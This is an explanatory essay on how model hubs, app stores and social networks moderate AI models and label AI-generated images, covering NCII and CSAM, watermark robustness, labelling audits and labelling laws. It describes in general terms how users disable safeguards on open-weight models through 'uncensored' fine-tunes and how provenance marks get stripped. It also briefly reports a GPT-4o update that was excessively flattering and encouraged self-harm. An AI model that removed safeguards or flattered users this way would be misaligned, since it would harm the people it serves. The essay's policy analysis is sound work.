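# Social networks, app stores and model hubs as a second line of defence against AI harms

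## How AI content and AI models reach the public

A distribution platform is a service through which AI content or AI models reach the public. Social networks and app stores are the familiar kinds. The third kind, the model hub, is a site where users upload and download AI models, much as programmers share code on GitHub. Hugging Face, a company founded in New York in 2016, runs the largest general hub, and Civitai is probably the largest devoted to image generation. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, put the figure at a little over 300,000 in August 2023.

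AI developers build safeguards into their systems, but harmful outputs still circulate, and anyone who downloads certain models can remove the safeguards. Legislators, researchers and victims have therefore turned to social networks, app stores and model hubs as a second line of defence. Much of the evidence concerns non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The main American clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The count includes grooming guides and "nudify" apps as well as images.

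### From the developer to the phone screen

In August 2022, the company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer, alter it and share it. Such open-weight models are not necessarily open source, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, most developers who publish weights keep their training code and data private.

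The weights then go to a hub, which stores the files, gives each model a page (a "model card") where the uploader describes it, and lets visitors search and sort by popularity. Hugging Face also hosts small public apps, called Spaces, in which visitors can try a model without installing anything. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that only 57,414 models, or 2.24% of those on the site, were linked to at least one Space. The true share is probably higher, because most Spaces do not declare which models they use. The top tenth of the linked models hold 79.8% of the links, so a few models clearly account for most of the public use.

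Next, other people change the model. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further on new data, such as thousands of drawings in one style. A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) gets a similar result from a small add-on file. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a table of weights W, while a LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a LoRA of rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The file therefore takes little computing power to train and is easy to share. A few pictures are enough to train a LoRA, which can teach a model a style, a pose or one person's face.

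Some users compress models instead of retraining them, using quantization to store each weight with fewer bits. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with about 12 billion weights, takes up roughly 24 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 6 gigabytes at four, which is small enough for an ordinary gaming computer. It also had more derivatives than any other model on Hugging Face when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) surveyed the site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of Hugging Face downloads were of models that had been modified at least twice.

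An app maker then builds a simple interface for the model and its add-ons. The model may run on the app maker's server, so the customer never handles a weight file. Some of these products are nudify apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. To reach phones, the maker needs an app store to list the app. The store's reviewers see an interface and a description, but not necessarily the model and add-ons behind them.

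Finally, somebody posts the picture on a social network. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) observes that people who share AI-generated images rarely disclose how they made them. The network therefore usually receives the picture, perhaps with a caption, but no record of the model that made it.

A user with some technical skill can download a model from a hub and generate harmful images at home without using an app store. If the user doesn't post the images, social networks have nothing to check either. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows the distribution chain with a loop, because people who modify models re-upload them to the hubs, where others can modify them again. The paper describes developers and hubs as the chain's bottlenecks.

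### Why safeguards hold on a server and not on a download

OpenAI released its image generator, DALL-E 2, four months before Stable Diffusion came out. Both companies announced safeguards, and OpenAI kept its model's weights on its own servers. It also filtered explicit images out of the training data, blocked prompts that asked for explicit content or named celebrities, checked the generated images, required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make non-consensual intimate images of particular people.

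Stability AI supplied Stable Diffusion 1.x with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier that blocked explicit pictures. The classifier was separate software running on the user's own machine, and users could switch it off. The company could not see who was breaking the licence. Derivatives of the model became effective tools for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

Hosted and open-weight models differ in who controls the computer they run on. On a hosted service, every request passes through the developer's machines, where the developer can refuse it, log it or ban the person who sent it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can decide whether to run filters alongside them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests puts the safeguard in the weights themselves, which makes it harder to remove than an external filter, but further training can undo it. Casper, O'Brien and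 colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. These altered models are usually called "uncensored".

A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, because withdrawing the file would not remove the copies people already had. This matters more as downloadable models improve, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight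 models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

A company that hosts its AI model can control how people use it, but it has to exercise that control. In late December 2025, people used the image editor in Grok, the hosted AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people, and at the peak it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Some protection does remain even after a company releases a model's weights. Stability AI removed adult content from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Kamachee and colleagues later found 186 explicit fine-tuned models based on the 2.x versions on Civitai, against 37,075 based on 1.x. These counts exaggerate the filter's effect, because people built far fewer models of any kind on 2.x. The ratio of explicit models to harmless ones is a fairer measure, and it was 0.20 for 2.x and 0.49 for 1.x. The filtering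 therefore seems to have reduced that ratio by a factor of two or three.

### Judging a picture and judging a tool

A platform can check individual pieces of content, such as pictures, videos and posts, which moderators judge as they stand. It can also check tools, such as models and apps, which can produce any number of things that do not exist yet.

In the summer of 2022, Hugging Face had to decide whether to keep hosting a model that wrote hate speech. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, had trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for hate speech. He ran the resulting chatbot on the board, where it posted more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name GPT-4chan. The company had no content policy that covered such a case. Its chief executive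 called Kilcher's training and experiments with the model "pretty bad and inappropriate", but was at first willing to keep the model online with more warnings and without the one-click demonstration. Staff then decided to block access altogether. One anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool". The objection had some merit, because a model that writes hate speech can also help a researcher build a detector for it.

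Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a hub could decide whether to act against a model. It could consider the intended use, as stated in the model's title and description. It could act on realised misuse once it learns of it. Or it could assess potential use, meaning what the model can do and how likely people are to do it. They compare these grounds to legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is by far the easiest to check because the evidence is on the model's page, but the uploader writes that page and could misstate the purpose. The other two grounds require someone to monitor how people use the model or predict how they will use it.

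In practice, hubs rely on evidence that is easy to collect. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) lists the usual means of checking models as model cards, tags, user reports and inspection of outputs, and *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) also describes a heavy reliance on what uploaders provide. An uploader can remove much of what a moderator would look at by choosing a bland title and leaving out incriminating sample images.

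Social networks have a better tool, called hash matching, for content they already know about. Software computes a compact fingerprint of an image and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abusive images, so one identification can catch later copies, including slightly altered ones. Mai and colleagues find no equivalent for taking down models specialised to depict a particular victim. Compressing a model or training it a little further changes the file, so it no longer matches an exact fingerprint of the original, and methods for recognising altered models are still immature.

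*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) explains why a hub cannot depend on running models and inspecting their output. Testers have to guess the right prompts, and Civitai has reported hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month. Testers also cannot use this method for CSAM, because even attempting to generate it is illegal in the United States and elsewhere. The paper instead proposes feeding random noise through the model with the LoRA attached, recording the activity inside the network and training a classifier on those recordings, without ever producing a picture. This method aims to detect whether somebody trained a LoRA directly on abusive images, but it does not establish what a LoRA might do in combination with other files.

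Much of the difficulty for model hubs is that users can combine models. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general inpainting model, which redraws part of a picture, and a LoRA of one individual. Neither is an abuse generator on its own, but the two together may be. App stores face the same problem because the editing operations behind a nudify app are also standard features of legitimate photo editors. Mai and colleagues cite a test of 155 face-swap services in which 70% complied with requests to put a face onto a nude image.

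For most purposes a model on a hub is a tool rather than content, but the line between the two is not perfectly clean. Generative models memorise some of their training data, and British law on indecent images of children already covers data that someone can convert into such an image. Gorwa and Veale think a generative model would fall within that wording under some conditions. A zip file of such images fits the wording easily, since each stored file unpacks into one picture. A model's weights instead encode a general function, and people can rarely recover particular pictures from them. One study that Mai and colleagues cite tried 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and extracted only 109 near copies.

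### The safe harbour

A platform's legal reasons to check uploads depend on its safe harbour, a rule that shields it from liability for what users upload. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a host only if it does not know about the illegal material or removes it promptly after finding out.

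The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and Section 230 in the United States both developed around posts, pictures and videos. The DSA reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Gorwa and Veale note that model hubs tend to fall below this threshold because their direct users are mostly developers. A model with a few thousand downloads can still reach millions of people through an app. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in August 2026 that Section 230 can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The case against Meta concerned social media addiction. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights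 group, and expects services of all sizes to find it harder to get such suits dismissed early.

### What would count as working

The central question is whether social networks, app stores and model hubs should act as a second check on AI, and whether their checks reduce harm or only move it elsewhere. A check can miss a harmful item, as when a LoRA of a real person sits on a hub under an innocent name. It can also block legitimate use, as when a researcher who wanted to use GPT-4chan to train a hate-speech detector lost access along with everyone else. Reducing one kind of failure tends to increase the other. A hub that removed every model capable of producing a nude image would miss fewer abusive models, but it would also remove many general-purpose ones.

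The remaining failure is displacement, in which a check works on one outlet but the users or files move to another. In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses, and users organised to archive more than 5,000 of them and re-upload them to Hugging Face. The number of re-uploaded files does not show how many people followed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats removal from a hub as a significant barrier for many casual misusers but a weak one for anyone motivated enough to look for another copy.

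## How a post gets an AI label, and where labels are lost

A social network can learn that a model made a picture from a mark the generator added to the file or a box ticked by the person posting it, or it can use software to guess from the picture itself. Reading a mark is less simple than it looks, because a mark leads to a visible label only if the generator adds it, it survives editing and uploading, the network checks for that kind of mark, and the app displays the result.

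### The marks in the file

C2PA is a standard for provenance metadata, which is data attached to a file that records how the file was made. It is named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and the public mostly knows it as "Content Credentials". The generator writes a manifest, a small record that can name the tool and list later edits. It adds an exact fingerprint (a hash) of the file's contents and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Software that opens the file can check the signature and recompute the hash. The check fails if somebody has altered the picture or the record since it was signed.

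A valid manifest is good evidence of which company issued the file, but not that the scene in the picture happened. If the manifest is missing, that is evidence of very little. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that files can lose their metadata when people upload, download, convert, resize or screenshot them. A screenshot lacks the original's manifest because it is a new file.

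The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news business, maintains a simpler label called Digital Source Type. This metadata field holds one term from a fixed list, with separate terms for a picture generated entirely by a model and for a composite with generated parts. OpenAI and Google put the term inside a C2PA manifest. Meta AI puts it in the ordinary photo metadata, which also holds captions and credits. The field has no signature there, so anyone can write or delete it, and it is lost in much the same ways as a manifest.

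SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is a watermark, meaning a signal embedded in the content itself. After a model has finished a picture, a neural network called the encoder changes the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, and a matching decoder can find the pattern later. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) say that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. They also tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, by marking 10,000 photographs and putting them through 30 common kinds of edit, such as colour changes, added noise and overlays. The decoder, set to wrongly flag about one unmarked image in a thousand, found the mark in 99.98% of the edited images, compared with 90.62% for the best rival system. When several edits were combined at full strength, SynthID-O's rate was 98.06%.

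Those are the developer's own figures, and they cover everyday edits, not deliberate removal. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible. Even with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, a network that checked 100 million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. This is one reason the researchers allow their system to give no verdict when the score is ambiguous.

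A watermark holds far less than a manifest. The tested version of SynthID holds 136 bits (17 bytes), enough for an identifier but hardly for an editing history. A decoder recognises only its own family of marks. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, so Google's and OpenAI's pictures now carry related signals. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. When OpenAI's public checking tool finds no mark, it gives no definite answer, because the picture may have lost its marks. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the picture may also have come from another company's model.

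### Between the generator and the feed

The companies' detectors have done less well in outside tests. In July 2026 Reuters made 40 pictures with Muse Image, Meta's new image generator, and ran them through the detector that Meta had just previewed. According to the Reuters report carried by GDN Online, the detector verified all 40 originals, but after Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their original size, it failed on 22 of them (55%). Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. People often crop pictures before sharing them. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, found that SynthID also missed a Google-generated picture that somebody had photographed off a screen.

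In August 2026, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS ran 243 tests across thirteen companies with AI generators. Seven of the companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector, although laws in California and the EU had just begun to require one. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every picture from the company's own generator.

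Reuters and Indicator tested tools that a person visits to check a single file. A social network relying on watermarks would need access to each company's decoder and would have to run it on nearly every upload. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to run orders of magnitude more often than encoders, so decoding could well become the bottleneck. Metadata takes less computation to read, provided that the file still has it and the network knows where to look.

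### What Indicator's audits found

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports more than 360 million items with AI labels on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram over 29 days in October 2024, counting only items whose labels users had seen. These figures don't show how many AI posts went unlabelled. To find that out, someone has to post material whose origin they already know.

Over three weeks in the autumn of 2025, Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta of Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such material. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. The only AI videos TikTok labelled were those from its own in-app generator. Indicator also found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools,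 so incompatibility between rival companies cannot fully explain the missing labels. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator traced the remaining failures to a combination of the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload. IPTC then published a breakdown of the results by generator, which explains much of the pattern.

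| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Results by generator |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Labelled everything from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta AI's content |
| Pinterest | 67% | Labelled content from OpenAI and Meta AI, but missed Google's |
| YouTube | about 50% | Labelled everything from OpenAI, but missed Meta AI's images |
| TikTok | about a third | Missed Meta AI's images |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Labelled some of Meta AI's images, and seems not to read C2PA |

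LinkedIn looks for a C2PA manifest and ignores the IPTC field in ordinary photo metadata. Meta AI marks its pictures only in the IPTC field, so LinkedIn can't recognise them as AI-generated. Instagram appears to check only the IPTC field, so it misses the manifests from OpenAI and Google. Pinterest seems to be the only one of the five platforms that checks both. It still missed Google's pictures, because Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA specification and Pinterest's software handles only the simpler form that OpenAI uses.

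The two scores of 67% are about what we would expect from platforms that could read two of the three generators. Instagram's score is harder to explain. If a third of its 105 test images came from Meta AI, reading the IPTC field reliably would have produced about 35 labels rather than 15. Something else must have caused Instagram to miss more than half of the labels it was equipped to apply.

IPTC suggests that every generator write the term in both places, which would take little work and would probably have raised several of these scores. Meta sits on the steering committee of C2PA, the standards group, yet Indicator found no sign that Meta's generator was attaching Content Credentials. TikTok joined the same committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

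Some labels are lost at the last step, when the app has the information but doesn't show it, or shows it where few people look. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes keep it for internal purposes. YouTube used to put most of its labels in the expanded description, which a viewer has to open. It now puts labels for realistic AI content directly below the player on long videos and on top of the picture on Shorts, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. AI Forensics, a European research group, found that creators' own disclosures on TikTok were often buried in a long string of hashtags.

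### How the losses multiply

Suppose that people post 1,000 AI pictures, and that the marking system works fairly well at every stage. The generator marks 95% of them. Of the marked pictures, 80% still have a readable mark after editing and uploading. The network recognises 70% of the surviving marks, and the app displays a label for 95% of the pictures that the network has recognised. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

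0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51

Of the 1,000 pictures, 950 get through the first stage, 760 through the second and 532 through the third, and about 505 end up with a label. About half of the labels are lost even though each stage passes at least 70% of the pictures that reach it. The rates can be multiplied even if the stages are not independent, because each rate applies only to the pictures that got through the stage before.

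In the same calculation, the total would rise from 505 to 532 if every generator marked every picture, and to 722 if the network recognised every surviving mark. On the evidence of the March audit, recognition is the weak stage on several platforms, and it is also the one a network can fix on its own. Recognition rates can differ widely from the average, though. Pinterest's was close to 100% for OpenAI's pictures and close to zero for Google's.

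Declarations and classifiers can catch some of the pictures that the marks miss. If they caught 30% of the 495 unlabelled pictures in the example, the total labelled would rise to about 650.

### Pictures that never had a mark

The first rate in that calculation can also be zero. Someone running an open-weight model can skip the watermarking step, just as they can skip Stable Diffusion's filter for explicit images, and they can also leave out C2PA and IPTC metadata. Developers can build the watermark into the generating process itself, but it may not survive further training. Publishing the watermarking software does not solve the problem either, since Gowal and colleagues consider watermarks particularly easy to remove once an attacker can study an open watermarking model.

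If 400 of the 1,000 pictures in the example came from models that don't mark their output, the marking route would label about half of the other 600, or roughly 300. Better metadata reading would not help label the 400 unmarked pictures. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can mark the output, but the maker of a nudify app has little reason to do so.

Indicator's March audit used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have publicly committed to marking their output. Its scores are therefore closer to a best case for metadata-based labelling than to an average for all AI images in circulation. Indicator said that labelling known AI content should be the relatively easy part. The abusive images that most concern legislators come disproportionately from altered open-weight models, so a network could label most AI content and still miss many of these images.

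### Declarations and guesses

For unmarked pictures, a network can ask the uploader or try to detect AI from the content. Asking works better than one might expect among people who have no reason to hide anything. For *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (2025), Maaike Kuipers, a master's student at Delft University of Technology, collected 12,315 short videos with AI-related hashtags from TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Of the TikTok videos, 37% had an AI label. Creators had applied nearly all of those labels, and TikTok had labelled only 1.5% of the videos.

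Kuipers then checked 308 videos from each platform by hand against the platform's own rules. On TikTok, 98% of the labels were appropriate (the precision), and 67% of the videos that needed a label had one (the recall). The recall figure is probably too high, because half the videos in the sample were unlabelled, compared with nearly two thirds of the full TikTok collection. Weighting the results to match the full collection lowers the recall to about 54%. AI Forensics got a similar result using another method. It found labels on around half of the synthetic images among TikTok's top search results in June 2025. On Instagram it found labels on 23%, but that was only 3 of 13 posts.

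Even the 54% figure comes from a favourable group, because people who tag a video #ai are not trying to pass it off as real. Somebody posting a fake nude of a classmate is unlikely to tick the box.

Networks have recently put more pressure on uploaders to label AI content. Before December 2026, Meta's help pages required uploaders to declare realistic AI video and audio but not still images. On 2 December, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending posts from users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Facebook moved the same day to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). YouTube, by contrast, states that a label alone does not change how it recommends a video. Meta's penalties give creators a reason to be honest only if Meta can detect unlabelled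 AI content.

Platforms increasingly use classifiers, programs trained to recognise AI content by its statistical traces. In May 2026, YouTube began to label videos automatically when its systems detect significant realistic AI use and the creator has not declared any. X was testing automatic detection and tagging in November, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). Pinterest combines metadata with image classifiers, according to PYMNTS's *Social Media Overhaul Platforms to Separate AI Content*. If those classifiers were running during the March audit, they did not make up for the Google metadata that Pinterest failed to read.

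There are few reliable public figures on how well classifiers work on images and video. YouTube's announcement gave no error rates. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia released a video detector that needs no watermark and scores each frame for signs that it was AI-generated. EBU Spotlight got mixed results from the demo version.

There is better evidence on text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial text detectors on passages based on the work of 99 authors. The detectors caught text from simple prompts almost every time, but missed far more when the language model had five samples of an author's writing to imitate. Scientific writing was the hardest genre to flag. The Decoder points out that a detector that rarely flags human writing may still miss a lot of AI writing. Text and images leave different traces, so these error rates do not apply to image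 detectors. But an image detector that does well on typical output can probably also fail on output that somebody has made less typical.

A classifier's usefulness also depends on how common AI posts are. A classifier might catch 90% of AI pictures and wrongly flag 2% of real ones. If 100 of every 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, it labels 90 of them and 18 real pictures, so one label in six is wrong. If only 10 in 1,000 are AI-generated, it labels 9 of them and about 20 real pictures, so most of its labels are wrong. A network can require stronger evidence before applying a label, but then it misses more AI pictures.

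### Real photographs with AI labels

Photographers ran into this in 2024, although the cause was metadata rather than a classifier. That May, Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" across its platforms. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reported that several Photoshop tools triggered the label even when AI had changed 1% or less of the picture. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and acknowledged the problem in *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study for the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI.

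The metadata in such cases could be accurate. For example, a photographer might have used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust, and the software recorded that. Meta's mistake was to turn that record into a claim about the whole picture. IPTC's list has separate terms for generated and partly generated images, so a network that checks which term was used can avoid some of these mistakes. It still has to decide how much editing deserves a label. Meta mostly avoided that decision with its new wording, which covers both cases.

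The complaints returned in September 2026. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) described users whose pictures were labelled "AI Content" after minor edits, such as removing the background in the design program Canva, while AI images went unlabelled. It suggested that Meta's system might be reacting to metadata or processing traces rather than to generated content. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) also reported labels on real photographs and missing labels on synthetic ones. Both articles rely on examples and don't give an error rate.

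Some unnecessary AI labels are still accurate. In Kuipers' sample, only 32% of the labels on YouTube Shorts were appropriate under YouTube's rules, but almost all the rest were on AI clips so plainly unrealistic that the rules did not require a label.

The consequences of a mistaken label for creators now depend on the platform. YouTube lets creators correct the label themselves, except in a few cases such as videos made with YouTube's own AI tools or videos whose C2PA metadata marks them as fully AI-generated. Under Instagram's December rules, a photographer could lose recommendations if the system mistakes a real picture for undeclared AI. Instagram has admitted that its systems "may not always get this right", and creators can ask for a review if they think it has made a mistake.

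## What labelling laws require of platforms

The networks in Indicator's audits had promised to label AI content, but the law mostly didn't require them to. More laws now require labels, although legislators disagree about who should add them. As of December 2026, China and India require social networks to label AI content, while the EU puts the duty on AI companies and professional users. California's rules for large platforms start on 1 January 2027 and cover only files that arrive with standard provenance data.

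| | EU | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | AI companies and professional users | AI companies, uploaders, platforms and app stores | Platforms, which must also get declarations from uploaders | Large AI companies; from 2027, large platforms and model hubs |
| What triggers a platform's duty | A systemic risk, for the largest platforms only | Metadata, a declaration or traces of AI | A declaration or the platform's own checks | Standard provenance data in the file |
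| What the platform must show | Nothing specific | A notice that the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated | A prominent label | Whether provenance data exists and which system made the content |
| In force | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older generators | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 2 August 2026 for AI companies; 1 January 2027 for platforms and hubs |
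| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; up to 6% under the DSA | Set by other laws | Loss of the safe harbour | $5,000 per violation |

To see how these rules differ, suppose a man uses a large company's video generator to make a realistic clip of his town's mayor taking a bribe. The generator adds a C2PA manifest and an invisible watermark. He records the clip off his screen, so his copy has no manifest, but the watermark may still be readable. He posts the copy on a large social network without declaring that it is AI-generated, and the network shows no label.

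### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets different duties for providers and deployers of AI systems. Providers, who put a system on the market under their own name, must add machine-readable marks that make its output detectable as AI-generated. Deployers are people or organisations that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. They must tell viewers when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake, meaning AI content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The disclosure can be less obtrusive if the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or satirical work.

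A network that only carries the mayor video is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system that made it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm this for online platforms in general. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels but does not require them to. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

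The man who posted the video is probably not in breach either. The Commission's examples of exempt personal use include deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media. The stricter draft guidelines would, according to Conventus Law, have denied the exemption to someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise policy decisions. Under the final version, the man would become a deployer if he regularly earned money from his channel, and he would then be in breach for posting the video without a label.

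The company behind the generator has a good defence because it marked the video, though its marks must withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as current technology allows. A company that relied only on a metadata manifest would be in a weaker position, because the Commission accepts less robust metadata only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the vehicle.

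The DSA comes closer to requiring labels from networks. Under it, very large platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections, and take reasonable measures against them. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the possible measures, and covers convincing fakes made with either AI or ordinary editing software. But a network can choose other measures, and one unlabelled video would not show that its overall response was inadequate. Kuipers also concluded that neither the DSA nor the AI Act directly obliges platforms to label AI content.

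It is therefore quite possible that nobody broke EU law in the case of the mayor video. The same is true if the man made it at home with an open-weight model. Article 50 covers complete AI systems released under open-source licences, but not models or other components on their own. A developer who uploads only the weights has no marking duty under the article, and neither does the hub that stores them.

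A network has duties for the AI tools it runs itself. Meta, for example, is the provider of its own image generator, so it must mark the pictures the generator makes. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, now has exclusive power to supervise AI systems built into very large platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems.

The marking duty only recently began to apply to most generators. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of generators on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. An EU ban on nudify systems began to apply on the same day. Deployers had no grace period for their duty to label deepfakes, but that duty does not cover deepfakes made before 2 August.

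In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply. Under the code, providers should combine digitally signed metadata with other marks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX, among those that signed the providers' section. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, but regulators will mainly check whether signatories have kept to the code, while other companies should expect more requests for information.

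Under the Commission's test for a visible label, people must be able to notice the label the first time they see the content, without special tools or extra clicks. A notice hidden under layers of menus fails the test, so a professional user could not have relied on the labels YouTube used to put in the expanded description. Deployers may use a platform's labelling tool if the result is clear enough.

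### China

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) place duties on nearly everyone who handles a file. AI companies must add a mark to the metadata and, for content that could mislead people, a label that people can see or hear. Users who post AI content must declare it. A platform must check each file's metadata and then choose between three notices:

- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it is.
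- If the metadata has no such mark but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it may be.
- If there is neither a mark nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it must tell viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

An uploader's admission produces only a "may be" notice, probably because the platform has not verified it and people can make false declarations, for instance to discredit a real recording. In all three cases, the platform must also write the result into the file's metadata, along with its own name or code and a number for the item. If the metadata survives, the next platform to receive the file can read the result instead of repeating the check.

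The man in the example is in breach because he did not declare the video. The network had to add the "suspected" notice if its software detected the watermark or other traces of AI. If the software found nothing, the case against the network is much weaker, because the measures do not set a minimum detection rate. A network with a poor detector could therefore have to add fewer labels than one with a good detector, unless regulators treat the poor detector as a failure in itself.

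The measures also prohibit maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding labels, or supplying tools to do so. An AI company may give a user output without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the company must keep a record for at least six months. Before listing an app, app stores must ask the developer whether the app generates AI content and check the developer's labelling documents.

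Internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities penalise violations under existing laws rather than a separate scale of fines, so the size of a fine depends on which law the violation falls under.

### India

India amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They cover "synthetically generated information", which Mondaq describes as audio and visual material that a computer has created or altered to seem real. The definition excludes text on its own and routine editing in good faith.

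India's rules require a service that offers tools for creating or spreading synthetic material to label that material prominently, as DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) explains. The material must also carry permanent metadata with a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible. An earlier draft would have required a visual label to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped this from the final rules.

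Before publishing an upload, social networks with at least five million registered users in India must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the upload if either the answer or the check shows that it is. The Chinese rules also combine declarations with detection, but in India a network must check even when a user has said that the content is real.

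The network in the example would have asked the man about the video, and he would have had to lie or not answer. Either way, the network would have had to run its own check. It could defend itself by showing that its checks were reasonable, but that would be difficult if the watermark was still readable and the network had not looked for one. If it knowingly allowed the unlabelled video or failed to act on it, it would not have exercised due diligence and could lose its safe harbour under section 79 of the Information Technology Act. The mayor could then try to hold the network liable for defamation. Losing the safe harbour carries no fixed fine, so the cost would depend on what the network had published and who sued.

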